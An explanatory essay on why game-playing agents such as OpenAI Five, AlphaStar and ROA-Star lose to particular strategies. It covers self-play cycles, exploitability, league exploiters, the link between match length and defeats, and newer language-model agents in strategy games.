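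A single rating captures only the transitive part of playing strength. AlphaStar's Grandmaster rating is good evidence of how often it would beat a typical opponent on the server, but it could still lose nearly every game against a particular plan.

An invented game with three StarCraft-like plans shows the difficulty. The rush plan attacks before the opponent is ready. The economy plan buys workers first and a large army later. The defence plan builds towers and a modest army early. The table gives the chance that the plan on the left wins.

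| | Against rush | Against economy | Against defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Economy | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Defence | 80% | 20% | 50% |

Suppose each new version of an agent trains only against the latest one and adopts whichever plan beats that version most often. The first version might rush, the second defend, the third build its economy and the fourth rush again. If each later version beats the one before it in 80% of games, the agent seems to improve steadily, but the fourth version is no better than the first.

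One remedy is fictitious play, in which each new version trains against an even mix of all earlier ones. The second version still switches to defence, but economy becomes the better choice only once defence makes up more than two-thirds of the mix, because until then economy loses too often to the old rushes. The agent stays with each plan for longer and longer, and eventually each plan makes up about a third of the mix.

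Vinyals and colleagues compared such methods in a simplified AlphaStar set-up with one map and only Protoss players. On their rating scale, a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in Elite bot scores 603.

| Training opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against any earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Even mix of earlier versions | 1,143 | 69% |
| Mix weighted towards the hardest opponents | 1,273 | 70% |
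| Half latest version, half weighted mix | 1,540 | 71% |

Training against only the latest version gave almost the highest rating, but the agent typically lost more often than it won against at least one earlier version of itself. The even mix prevented much of this forgetting but produced a far weaker agent. Combining the two methods kept the advantages of both.

### The missing fourth plan

Playing against past copies gives an agent practice only against plans that some copy has used. Suppose an agent trained in the invented game scouts early, recognises each of the three plans and chooses a good counter, but none of its opponents has ever built aircraft.

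| | Against rush | Against economy | Against defence | Average of the three | Against aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting agent | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Aircraft | 10% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 50% |

The scouting agent wins 90% of its training games. If opponents chose evenly among all four plans, it would win 70%. But a person who discovers its weakness against aircraft will build them every time, and the agent will win only 10% of those games.

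Aircraft is a poor plan against most opponents, so self-play might well abandon it before the scouting agent appears. The scouting agent beats the rush, the rush beats aircraft, and aircraft beats the scouting agent. Without aircraft in the population, this cycle is hidden and the scouting agent looks like the best. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that seems dominated could always be part of a cycle that is only partly visible.

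This could also explain how weaker players beat the one-on-one Dota 2 bot that Sumail had called unbeatable, since they needed only a plan that worked against this bot.

### Nash equilibrium and exploitability

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each side, where neither side can gain by changing only its own. When both sides have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy wins at least half its games on average against any opponent, counting a draw as half a win. With only the three original plans, the equilibrium is to choose each at random a third of the time. This mix wins (50 + 20 + 80)/3 = 50% of games against a rush, and the same share against each of the other two plans.

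Exploitability is how far an agent falls short of that guarantee against its best possible opponent. An agent that always rushes wins only 20% against defence, so its exploitability is 30 percentage points. If it rushes half the time and plays each other plan a quarter of the time, its win rate against defence is

0.5 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 42.5%,

and its exploitability is 7.5 points. The equal mix has an exploitability of zero.

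These figures hold only if the three plans are the only ones available. The scouting agent beats the equal mix 90% of the time, so once scouting is possible, the mix has an exploitability of 40 points. Adding aircraft makes the scouting agent just as exploitable. In the enlarged game, one equilibrium strategy is to play the scouting agent, the rush and aircraft a third of the time each, even though aircraft had seemed a poor plan.

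Calculating exploitability exactly requires finding the best possible opponent. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, could do this for a form of poker with a six-card deck, but Dota 2 and StarCraft II are far too large. For those games, researchers can only set a lower bound. If an opponent reliably wins 75% of its games against the agent, the agent's exploitability is at least 25 percentage points. Failing to find such an opponent doesn't show that none exists.

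### How circular real games are

The invented game exaggerates the problem, because in real games a strong player beats a beginner with almost any plan. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents how many styles at that strength beat one another in a cycle. The shape is widest in the middle and narrows towards the top, where skill matters more than style.

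Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that the circles can be enormous. In their construction, two players first send each other identification numbers through harmless moves, such as tiny turns on the spot. Each then looks up in a shared table which of them should win, and they play accordingly. This allows any pattern of wins and losses, including one huge circle. At 60 yes-or-no signals a second, ten minutes of play carries 36,000 bits, enough to identify 2^36,000 different strategies. At OpenAI Five's 7.5 actions a second, it would still carry 4,500 bits.

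No sensible player would use these strategies, many of which are designed to lose. The proof shows that nobody could train against every possible strategy, but a strong agent may not need to. If there really are few distinct styles of play at high skill levels, a strong agent has relatively few left to master.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested this idea on small board games by sampling about 1,000 computer players per game, and found the expected shape. When they simulated training with populations of different sizes, small populations kept cycling among strategies, while those above a critical size nearly always reached the strongest one. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar shape in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

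The evidence for StarCraft II is weaker because it comes from AlphaStar's own training population. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that it describes those players rather than the game itself. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found that the number of circular relations in that population correlated strongly with strength, unlike in the board game Hex. The top may therefore not narrow in StarCraft II as it does in board games.

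Czarnecki and colleagues show that a population of agents is guaranteed to improve if it covers every style in a suitable group around its current level and each new agent beats them all. But they see no simple way to find out how many styles it must cover without searching the whole game.

### How OpenAI Five chose its opponents

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. That split would not stop the cycle in the three-plan game. If the latest version rushes and the older ones are evenly split among the three plans, defence wins 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% of games, so the agent would still switch to defence.

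Playing against older versions of itself helps an agent more if its network can learn several strategies and choose among them based on the opponent's moves. These games reward the agent for retaining its responses to old strategies.

Berner and colleagues wanted the agent to spend these games on old versions that could still challenge it. Each old version i had a quality score q_i, and the system chose it with a probability p_i proportional to e^(q_i). Every ten iterations, the current version joined the pool with a score equal to the highest already there. If the current agent then beat version i, that version's score fell:

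q_i ← q_i − 0.01/(N p_i),

where N is the number of old versions. If the old version won, its score stayed the same.

Dividing by p_i makes up for the fact that some versions play less often. If the current agent beats version i with probability w_i, the expected fall per game against the pool is

p_i × w_i × 0.01/(N p_i) = 0.01 w_i/N.

How fast a version's score falls therefore depends on the agent's win rate against it, not on how often the two play. Suppose two of 100 old versions start with equal scores, and the agent always beats one and beats the other half the time. After 50,000 games against the pool, their expected scores have fallen by 5 and 2.5, so the system is about 12 times as likely to choose the harder opponent (e^2.5 ≈ 12).

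This rule directs practice towards known weaknesses, but every opponent in the pool is an earlier version of the current agent. OpenAI trained those versions to play well in general, not to find faults in the current one. If none of them pulled creeps around the map, the rule could not select an opponent that did.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind trained opponents for exactly that purpose. Its league contained twelve learning agents of three types, along with saved copies of their earlier versions.

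| Type | Number | Trained against | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | One for each race | The league's past players and current main agents | Beat every opponent |
| Main exploiter | One for each race | Current main agents only | Find weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiter | Two for each race | The league's past players | Find weaknesses shared across the league |

Vinyals and colleagues chose opponents for main agents and league exploiters roughly in proportion to how often each opponent beat the agent in training, so each agent met its hardest opponents most often. If three past players beat a main agent in 10%, 30% and 60% of games, the agent would meet them in those same proportions. Main agents also played a fixed share of games against current main agents, which preserved the fast learning of ordinary self-play.

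A main exploiter can succeed with a plan that is poor against other opponents. In the invented game, an exploiter that built aircraft would win 90% of its games against the scouting agent, and its losses to the rush wouldn't matter. DeepMind compares this to a player practising with friends whose job is to expose the player's flaws. Copies of the exploiter then join the league, so the main agent has to learn a defence.

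According to Huang and colleagues, an exploiter added a copy of itself to the league when its win rate was high enough or its time ran out. It might then be reset to the original agent, which had learned only from human games, so that it could find a different weakness instead of refining the same strategy.

Human games also helped the agent keep using strategies that it would otherwise have dropped because it still played them badly. In some training games, a main agent received a summary of a human player's strategy, including the first 20 buildings and units, and earned extra reward for building in a similar order. In other games, it received no summary and could choose its own strategy, as it did against people on the public server.

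In the simplified set-up, an agent trained without human data had a rating of only 149. Starting from imitation raised this to 1,020, adding the penalty for straying from human play raised it to 1,400, and adding the human build orders raised it to 1,540. Main exploiters then raised it to 1,693, and league exploiters to 1,824. Human data therefore made a larger difference than the exploiters, though their effect was still substantial.

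Vinyals and colleagues also assessed exploitability by comparing whole leagues, each represented by its best mix of players. Performance on this measure rose from 6% with main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both types. All these figures come from matches between trained agents, so a plan missing from every league would not affect them.

In the full training run, the main exploiters did worse against the main agents over time. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. The main agents also improved against test agents outside the league that followed particular human strategies. This supports that interpretation, at least for strategies that people already used.

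Huang and colleagues saw the same decline when they rebuilt AlphaStar's training, but concluded that the exploiters were losing their ability to find weaknesses. Against a strong main agent, an exploiter searching freely through an enormous number of strategies may never find one that wins. Both interpretations could be partly right, but AlphaStar's losses to the cannon rush show that some weaknesses remained.

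### Positions that good players avoid

Self-play also gives an agent little practice in some positions within a match, because a position comes up only if both sides make the moves that lead to it. As copies of the agent improve, they stop making certain moves, so the agent gets less practice in the positions those moves lead to. Lanctot and colleagues point out that agents trained against equilibrium opponents may not learn to handle parts of a game that those opponents never reach.

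A person can deliberately steer the agent into positions that self-play rarely reaches. Suppose a position requires three strange moves by the opponent and three normal moves by the agent. If a copy of the agent makes each strange move 1% of the time, and the agent makes each normal move half the time, self-play reaches the position once in 8 million games (0.01³ × 0.5³). Against a person who always makes the strange moves, the agent reaches it once in eight games.

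Such a position isn't necessarily bad for the agent. The strange moves may be ones a good human player would easily punish, but the agent may still respond badly because its copies learned to avoid playing them.

By the same reasoning, odd strategies can lead to odd late-game positions. Two copies of the agent that reach minute 50 have usually followed a familiar path, with the usual items and towers falling in the usual order. A human team that opens strangely and survives may reach minute 50 in a position that two copies would almost never create. Each additional unusual decision takes the match further from the agent's experience. On this view, a long match should cause special trouble only if it leads to unfamiliar positions.

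Lanctot and colleagues tested how strongly agents depend on the players they trained with. They trained pairs of agents in laser tag, a game in which each agent scores by tagging the other with a beam of light. They repeated the training with different random starting conditions, then matched agents from separate runs. On the easiest map, the pair's combined score fell 34.2%, from 30.44 to 20.03. On the hardest, where players saw less of the map, it fell 71.7%, from 20.15 to 5.71.

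Training against a mix of policies reduced these losses to 5.5% and 15.0%. In two other games, where the agents had little need to respond to each other, swapping partners reduced the score by only 0.3% and 2.2%. The laser tag result is strong evidence that agents can become too specialised to their training partners. It doesn't show directly that one side became easier to beat, because the measure sums both players' points.

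### Self-play in Minecraft

In a newer experiment, self-play helped in one setting and hurt in another. In *PillagerBench*, Schipper, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built two contests in the video game Minecraft, each between teams of two. In Mushroom War, teams grow and harvest mushrooms and can sabotage each other. In Dash & Dine, they grow ingredients and make food, and have to choose recipes that their opponents can't easily disrupt.

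Schipper and colleagues' agent, TactiCrafter, uses a language model whose weights stay fixed between games. The agent adapts by revising written notes on its tactics, how the game works and what its opponent does. The researchers had it play 20 two-minute games in a row against an identical copy, and repeated this three times for each contest. Every five games, they tested it against opponents that followed fixed scripts.

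| Contest | Average points lead before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom War | −8 | −1.8, after 15 games |
| Dash & Dine | 3 | −5.2, after 20 games |

Self-play made the agent lose by less in Mushroom War, but turned its average lead into a deficit in Dash & Dine. Schipper and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the opponent's strategy matters in each game. More efficient harvesting helps against any team in Mushroom War, whereas in Dash & Dine the agent's tactics became specialised to playing against a copy of itself.

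Another of their tests only partly supports this. After five games against one scripted opponent, the agent played either the same opponent again or a different one. In Dash & Dine, it won 60% of games against the same opponent and 44% against a different one, while in Mushroom War it won 33% either way. But its average points lead was better against the familiar opponent in both contests, by about 4.8 points in Dash & Dine and about 4 in Mushroom War. Specialisation therefore seems to have affected the score in both contests but the win rate in only one.

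The experiment was small, and rewriting notes over 20 games is very different from adjusting a network's weights over millions. It still shows that practice against a copy of itself can make an agent worse against other opponents.

### When an agent can afford not to adapt

In a two-sided zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium player doesn't need to adapt to avoid being exploited. Dota 2 is such a game if each team counts as one player. The equilibrium guarantee holds against every opponent, including one that studies the agent for 50 games and then plays the best counter it can find. In the three-plan game, knowing that the agent chooses each plan a third of the time doesn't help an opponent that can't predict the next choice.

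Such a player gives up some wins in return for safety. Against someone who always rushes, the equal mix wins only half its games, while always defending would win 80%. Lanctot and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their small poker game, where the method closest to equilibrium won less against fixed opponents than two more exploitable methods.

A close approximation to equilibrium would also be fairly safe. The agent with an exploitability of 7.5 points would still win at least 42.5% of its games. But nobody knows how close OpenAI Five or AlphaStar came to equilibrium. A high win rate in training doesn't show that an agent is close, since the scouting agent won 90% of its training games but had an exploitability of 40 points. An agent that exploitable is not safe unless it can adapt.

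## Do long games cause the losses, or only accompany them?

The four explanations differ on whether match length itself matters. If the learning signal doesn't reach far enough ahead, or training contains too few late positions, an agent should have particular trouble in long matches. If people win by repeating a trick or using a plan the agent didn't encounter in self-play, they can do it within twenty minutes, and a long match may only mean that the opponents were good.

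### Twenty-four matches

The best evidence is Berner and colleagues' published list of 24 matches, which gives the date, length and result of each. OpenAI Five played them between June 2018 and April 2019, winning 19 and losing 5. Dividing the matches at 35 minutes shows a clear pattern.

| Period | Under 35 minutes | Over 35 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 2018 | 7 wins, no losses | no wins, 5 losses |
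| October 2018 to April 2019 | 9 wins, no losses | 3 wins, no losses |
| Whole list | 16 wins, no losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

If length and result were unrelated, all five losses would fall among the eight longest matches only about once in 760 times. But this figure makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because the 35-minute cut-off was chosen after seeing the results. The cut-off falls in the gap between the longest win under 35 minutes, which took 31 minutes 33 seconds, and the shortest loss, which took 35 minutes 47 seconds.

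The usual match length, 45 minutes, is a cut-off that doesn't depend on these results. The agent won 17 of the 19 shorter matches and two of the five longer ones. If losses were unrelated to match length, at least three of the five losses would fall among the five longest matches about 4% of the time. But this calculation treats the matches as independent, and many belonged to a series against the same team.

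The list gives three wins the same length, 31:33, and two others the same length, 20:51. Such coincidences are unlikely among 24 matches, so some of these entries may be copying errors. If the three repeats were actually wins of more than 35 minutes, the agent's record above that length would be six wins and five losses.

### Surrenders and strong opponents

Nine of OpenAI Five's wins ended when the human team surrendered, all in under 28 minutes. The agent never surrendered. A human team that falls hopelessly behind at minute 25 may surrender a minute later, which gives the agent a quick win. If the agent falls hopelessly behind at minute 25, it plays on until it loses its Ancient, perhaps at minute 38, so the match counts as a long loss even though the decisive mistakes came just as early.

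Leaving out the surrenders reduces the difference in length between wins and losses but doesn't eliminate it. The ten remaining wins had a median length of about 32 minutes, compared with about 46 for the five losses. Seven of those wins took less than 35 minutes, but none of the losses did.

Strong opponents could account for much of the rest. They survive attacks that would defeat a weaker team, so their matches last longer, and they also win more often. In the following invented example, the agent plays 100 matches against weak teams and 100 against strong ones. Match length has no effect on its chances of winning against either group.

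| Opponents | Under 35 minutes | Over 35 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teams | 81 wins in 90 (90%) | 9 wins in 10 (90%) |
| Strong teams | 10 wins in 20 (50%) | 40 wins in 80 (50%) |
| All teams | 91 wins in 110 (83%) | 49 wins in 90 (54%) |

Most of the long matches were against better teams, so the bottom row alone makes the agent look as if it fades in long matches.

We also can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the opposition in the real list of losses. Four of the five losses were to Team Secret, paiN Gaming and the Chinese stars, and the fifth was the handicap match with heroes chosen by the audience. Only one match against a top professional team between June and August 2018 ended quickly, which is too few for a comparison. The agent won that match when Secret surrendered after 17 minutes.

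### After August 2018

From October 2018 onward, the agent won all 12 of its listed matches, including three that lasted more than 35 minutes. On 5 October it beat Team Lithium, a professional team, in two matches that each lasted over 48 minutes and used line-ups from The International. The third long win was the first game against OG, which took 38 minutes.

These wins count against explanations based on a permanent feature of the agent. OpenAI Five's weights were still frozen during play, and it had still been trained on matches cut into two-second stretches. If either made it unable to play late games well, it should have struggled against Lithium too.

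More or better training fits the change more easily. By early October, the agent had gone through about 50% more training iterations than it had at The International. OpenAI had also doubled the size of its LSTM and, two days before the Lithium matches, begun giving it information about when Roshan would reappear. The agent at The International had also had little time to adjust to recent changes. OpenAI had moved it to a new version of Dota 2 on 17 August and, the next day, adopted the new courier rule and removed some observations labelled "cheating" in its records. Those changes can't explain the two losses to Secret, which came more than a week earlier.

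Three long wins are still a small sample. An agent that lost half its long matches would win three in a row one time in eight, and Lithium may have been easier to beat than the teams at The International. The final version's 42 defeats in Arena would be a much better sample, but Berner and colleagues don't break them down by length.

### Fast wins and slow losses

OpenAI attributes both the quick wins and the slow losses of the early versions to the same style of play. Those versions put group fights ahead of gathering resources and could not recover if the fights failed. OpenAI also says the agent's "signature high-pressure playstyle" came from the private couriers. Even the final agent used resources and slow-recharging abilities more readily than people, who tend to save them for a better opportunity.

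A style like this can be a good choice and still produce a losing record in long matches. Suppose an agent uses all its resources on an early attack, which wins the match by minute 25 in 60% of cases. When the attack fails, the agent has less left than its opponents and wins only 30% of the time. Over 100 matches, it wins 60 early and 12 late, for a total of 72. If it had saved its resources, it might have won 55.

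In this example, the agent can lose even if it plays well at minute 45, because it enters the late game with less gold and fewer items. An equally skilled human team in the same position would lose about as often. Training the agent on more late positions would help little, because the decision that led to the long losses came in the first twenty minutes.

OpenAI viewed the first 20 to 35 minutes of both matches at The International favourably, which seems to suggest that long games do cause the losses. If the agent really was ahead at minute 30, it must have lost the lead through its later play.

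But it's hard to tell who is ahead in a game like this. The agent's own estimate of who was ahead was based on the assumption that its opponents played as it did, and a position that favours the agent against a copy of itself may favour human opponents who know better how to use it. Kill counts are no more reliable, since the agent had more kills than paiN while paiN was destroying its towers.

*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) suggests how misleading an apparent lead can be. The researchers collected positions from eight games and had computer players finish each one many times. They then compared pairs of positions and counted how often the one with the better visible score led to the worse result, which they call a scoreboard trap. This happened in 8% of pairs in backgammon, 16% in chess, where the score was the value of the pieces left, and 68% in Othello,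 where it was the number of discs.

Most of their work concerns Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization in which players found cities, research technology and fight rivals over many turns. In 120-turn games, 55% of pairs from the first tenth of the game were traps, compared with 8% from the last tenth. A lead on the scoreboard therefore means much more near the end. Dota 2 wasn't among the eight games, but the result is a reason to be wary of saying that OpenAI Five was winning both matches and then weakened.

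Liu and colleagues also report that the score becomes a worse guide as games get longer. Its average correlation with the final score was 0.81 in 60-turn games, 0.53 in 70-turn games and 0.12 in 80-turn games. This trend is uncertain because they used only ten games of each length. The share of traps was 54% in the 80-turn games but 26% in their larger set of 120-turn games, so the score doesn't seem to become steadily less reliable with length.

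### How far ahead the agent looked

If OpenAI Five did poorly in long matches because training undervalued distant rewards, a longer discount horizon should have helped. Berner and colleagues tested this with an agent that had trained at a horizon of 180 seconds. They continued training it at several longer horizons and, for comparison, at 180 seconds. They chose a skilled agent because they didn't expect a beginner to plan far ahead at any horizon.

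Longer horizons raised the agent's win rate against the version it started from. The gains continued up to the longest horizons tested, between 6 and 12 minutes, but each increase added less than the one before. That would make sense if many important consequences arrive within a few minutes. A reward two minutes away keeps 51% of its value at a horizon of 180 seconds, 72% at 360 seconds and 85% at 720 seconds, so the first doubling adds more than the second.

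The experiment is good evidence that training can connect actions with rewards several minutes later. It is weaker evidence about long matches, because the results are overall win rates, and an agent that plans eight minutes ahead may use that ability to win at minute 25. To show that a short horizon caused the slow losses, OpenAI would have needed to find larger gains in longer matches.

There is a similar gap in the plans for the next 30 to 90 seconds that Raiman and colleagues read from the agent's memory. The small networks they trained for this could detect attacks further in advance in later versions of the agent. Their predictions of what the agent's own team would attack were best after about 10,000 of the 56,000 versions, but their predictions of what the enemy would attack kept improving until the end. So the agent was apparently still learning to anticipate its opponents long after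 it had learned to form its own plans.

Raiman and colleagues scored the predictions over whole games. Comparing accuracy at minute 10 and minute 40 would have been more useful here. If the next attack was much harder to predict from the agent's memory at minute 40, the agent may have been planning less by then. If the predictions were equally accurate at both times, weak planning would be a less likely cause of late losses.

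### Length and newer agents

In a long game, agents built on language models must also handle a growing text description of the game, a difficulty that OpenAI Five largely avoided. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained LoGos, a language model that plays Go by reading the list of moves so far and choosing the next one. In 88.6% of 1,000 test positions, the larger of two versions chose a move that the Go program KataGo also recommended, but its accuracy fell as the list of moves grew.

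To choose move 200, the model has to work out from 199 coordinates which stones are still on the board. Ma and colleagues therefore repeated the training with an added grid of numbers showing the current position. With the grid, accuracy stayed high after more than 200 moves.

This is stronger evidence about length than match results are, because Ma and colleagues tested each position separately, so surrenders and strong opponents could not have produced the decline. The effect of the grid also suggests that the model declined mainly because it had lost track of the position, since late Go positions were not too hard for it when given the grid. KataGo, which always receives the current board, showed no decline, but this comparison is less independent because KataGo also supplied the correct answers.

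The same cause can't explain much about OpenAI Five. At every step, it received a fresh description of everything its team could see, so it had to rely on memory only for what was out of sight.

Two studies of language-model agents in long strategy games attribute losses to neglect of slow investments and distant threats. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *SAGA* that the full description of a Freeciv game exceeds 15,000 tokens (pieces of text) per step late in the game. They argue that agents which read all of it and plan everything at once overreact to urgent events, such as an approaching army, and put off buildings whose benefits come slowly.

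The SAGA agent looks up details only when it needs them, makes separate plans for areas such as cities and the army, and reviews its goals every six turns. In a comparison with five other designs that used the same language model, with ten games each, SAGA finished with an average of 16.3 buildings, while the best of the others had 7.5. SAGA also had the highest average score, 60.7 compared with 47.8 for the runner-up, but scores varied so much that this difference could be chance.

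Removing the regular goal reviews lowered SAGA's score to 45.1 and its buildings to 5.9, while its average military strength rose from 59.3 to 67.5. Without the reviews, the agent abandoned research partway and switched production before finishing buildings, but it still reacted to threats.

One of SAGA's worst games shows how an early choice can look like a late failure. The agent's main cities kept producing unnecessary soldiers instead of markets, and its border cities got soldiers but never walls. Rivals took those border cities late in the game, but the agent could have built the walls much earlier.

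Every game in the study stopped at turn 150, so the study doesn't show whether SAGA or the other agents play worse in longer games. Jin and colleagues chose that limit partly because of the snowball effect, in which early advantages increasingly decide what happens later. This effect also makes late results a poor measure of how well an agent plays late in the game.

*LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026) describes strategic drift, a related problem in StarCraft II in which an agent's individual decisions stop forming a consistent strategy over thousands of steps. The paper's remedy, EpicStar, gives the agent a store of successful past episodes to consult. When Jin and colleagues rebuilt EpicStar for Freeciv, it had the lowest average score of the six designs, 35.4. How well EpicStar works may depend on how easily the agent can find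 a past episode that resembles its present situation.

Agents also fail to watch for defeats that approach slowly. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) tested language models from four families in 23 full games of Civilization VI, a commercial game that can last more than 300 turns. The agents won three games. Their instructions advised them to check every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning, but on average they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of 20 defeats that they could have seen coming, they didn't check at all in the last 20 turns.

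The agents carried out only about half to two-thirds of their stated plans within ten turns, counting partly completed plans as half, though they may have had good reasons to drop some of the rest. These habits can do more damage late in a game even if they don't get worse. Failing to check a rival's progress does no harm at turn 50 if nobody is close to winning, but it can lose the game at turn 250.

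Liu and colleagues come closest to comparing an agent's early and late play directly. Their software can save a Freeciv game at any turn, let an agent take over from there, and replay the same position many times. They tested agents from the first turn of a 120-turn game and from positions saved at turn 40.

| Agent | Average final score, starting at turn 1 | Starting at turn 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model before training | 7.4 | 40.7 |
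| The same model after training with various rewards | 21 to 23 | 52 to 60 |

The untrained model did far better when it started from positions saved at turn 40. When it played from the first turn, it was wiped out in 30% of games. Part of the difference comes from what the civilisations in the saved positions had already built. Still, the result suggests that this model's low scores in full games came largely from a poor start.

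Liu and colleagues also tested whether a more far-sighted training signal helps. They trained a second language model to judge which of two positions would turn out better, and rewarded the playing agent whenever this judge rated its position higher. In the stage of training that began at turn 40, the average final score rose by 8.9 points with the judge and by 5.0 with a reward based only on the final score. The benefit disappeared over full games: after all stages of training, the best agent trained with the judge averaged 23.35, compared with 23.21 for the one rewarded only at the end.

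### A test that would settle it

To find out whether an agent plays late positions badly, researchers could start matches there. For Dota 2, the test might work like this:

1. Save positions at minute 40 from matches between human teams. Keep only those that are truly even, meaning that two equally strong teams who play on from there several times each win about half.
2. Choose a group of human opponents and measure how often the agent beats them in full matches. Suppose it wins 70%.
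3. Find a human team that also beats these opponents 70% of the time in full matches.
4. Have both the agent and this team play the same opponents from the saved positions, taking each side equally often, with no surrenders.

The comparison team is needed because a stronger side has less time to use its advantage when a match starts at minute 40, so any strong team's win rate might drop from 70% to 60%. If the comparison team and the agent both won 60% from the late positions, the agent would have no special weakness there, and its losses in long games would have to come from its earlier play or its opponents. If the team won 60% and the agent only 45%, the agent would be worse at the late game. Reliably telling these two outcomes apart would take about 170 matches for the agent and another 170 for the team.

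An agent with a memory shouldn't start at minute 40 with that memory empty. To fill it, the researchers could first run the observations from the original match through the agent's network, as OpenAI did when it replayed a game against OG through successive versions of Rerun to see how their estimated chances of winning changed.

They could also repeat the test with evenly balanced positions taken from self-play. If the agent matched the comparison team from the self-play positions but did worse from the human ones, the cause would be unfamiliar positions. If it did worse from both, being late in the game would be the more likely cause.

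Because OpenAI Five has been retired, the test would need another agent. The software that Liu and colleagues released already saves and replays positions in Freeciv. However, they did not choose their saved positions to be even, and their opponents were the game's built-in computer players. A proper test would still need even starting positions and opponents of known strength.

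## Do the weaknesses run out once agents are trained against them?

OpenAI responded to Pajkatt's early magic wand by adding the item to its bot's training. Developers can eventually remove all such weaknesses this way if an agent has only a few, but if many remain after each fix, a patient opponent will always find another way to win. A LessWrong discussion, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, describes the same two possibilities for Go programs, which may have one or two bugs that some extra training could remove, or so many errors that a new attacker always finds a new exploit.

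Researchers have tested this in StarCraft II and Go by repeatedly training agents against programs built to beat them.

### Giving exploiters a direction

When Huang and colleagues at Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar's league, they attributed its exploiters' declining success to searching poorly for weaknesses rather than running out of weaknesses to find. So when training their own agent, ROA-Star (2023), they gave most exploiters a particular strategy to try.

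Huang and colleagues grouped 120,938 recorded games between Protoss players by similarity and picked 193 strategies, each described mainly by its first 20 buildings and units. The main agent practises these strategies too. For each strategy, the training system tracks how often the main agent wins and how far it strays from the planned order.

These records guide two new types of exploiter:

- **Exploitative exploiters** take a strategy from the 10% that work best for the main agent. They start as copies of the main agent and practise only that strategy, so they look for weaknesses in how the main agent handles its units.
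- **Explorative exploiters** take a strategy from the 15% that the main agent carries out least accurately. They start from an imitation of human play and learn to carry out the plan properly, so the main agent finally meets a competent version of it.

AlphaStar rewarded agents for how closely their whole building order matched the plan, so an agent could earn most of the reward by making the common units and skipping the one unusual building that the plan depended on. ROA-Star's explorative exploiters instead earn reward for each correct item only until their first mistake, and an extra training term makes the correct item more likely where the mistake occurred.

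Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on six strategies that the main agent rarely carried out well. Exploiters trained with AlphaStar's reward never learned to make the last item on the list, while those trained with the new method made it correctly 50% to 80% of the time when all the earlier items were correct.

### Predicting what the opponent is building

Huang and colleagues also added opponent modelling, which predicts an opponent's strategy from what the agent has seen. They trained a separate network on human games to estimate how many units of each type the opponent has, which technologies it is researching and where its important buildings are. The policy receives this network's summary of the opponent as an extra input.

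Good predictions require information, so the agent also earns a reward for scouting. During training, the system knows what the opponent really has and can measure the prediction's error, H. Every 30 seconds it pays

r = max(H(t) − H(t_min), 0),

where t is the start of the interval and t_min is the moment within it when the error is lowest. If a scout reaches the enemy base and the error falls from 12 to 9, the agent earns 3. If the error only grows, the agent earns nothing but pays no penalty, because prediction gets harder as a game goes on.

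After five days of training, the agent with these additions did better against all four fixed strategies in a test. Its win rate rose by 6 to 10 percentage points against three of them, and from 22% to 52% against Stalkers, soldiers that can learn to teleport short distances. It also found new enemy buildings sooner.

To separate the effects of the changes, Huang and colleagues trained five versions for five days each and ran 100 games between every pair of saved agents. The table shows each final agent's lowest win rate against any one opponent.

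| Version | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar, as rebuilt by Tencent | 6% |
| With exploiters that try strategies at random | 12% |
| With opponent modelling and the scouting reward | 19% |
| With exploitative and explorative exploiters | 21% |
| ROA-Star, with all the changes except random choice | 50% |

With either improvement alone, the agent lost about four games in five to at least one opponent. With both, no opponent in the test beat it that often. The combination may have worked so much better because an agent that can carry out a good defence still has to notice in time that it needs one.

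After ten days, Huang and colleagues tested the main agents against everything in both leagues, including the exploiters. In their worst matchups, the rebuilt AlphaStar won 1% of games and ROA-Star won 44%. The rebuilt version had far less training than DeepMind's original, so these figures don't show how the original would have done.

Another StarCraft II project suggests that exploiters can stay effective throughout training. *TStarBot-X* (2020) trained one main agent alongside eight exploiters for 57 days, with different starting models and ways of choosing opponents. The main agent kept improving, but the exploiters kept catching up with it. This supports Huang and colleagues' suspicion that an exploiter may fail because its search was poor, not because its opponent is robust.

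### Sixty-five games against professionals

Huang and colleagues then let professionals look for weaknesses. Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed each played 20 games against the final ROA-Star, in two sets of ten a week apart. They could watch replays during breaks, and the researchers encouraged them to try different ways of beating the agent. herO, the second-ranked Protoss player in the world, played two shorter series. Every game was Protoss against Protoss, and the three 20-game series used a single map.

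| Professional | World ranking with Protoss | ROA-Star's wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| herO | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Jieshi | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12 | 8 |
| MacSed | 39 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 35 | 30 |

ROA-Star won 54% of the games, but with so few games, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 66%. The order of the results is more revealing. At first, ROA-Star led all three of the players who faced it 20 times, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. It finished level with Jieshi and MacSed, so it must have lost more than half of its later games against them.

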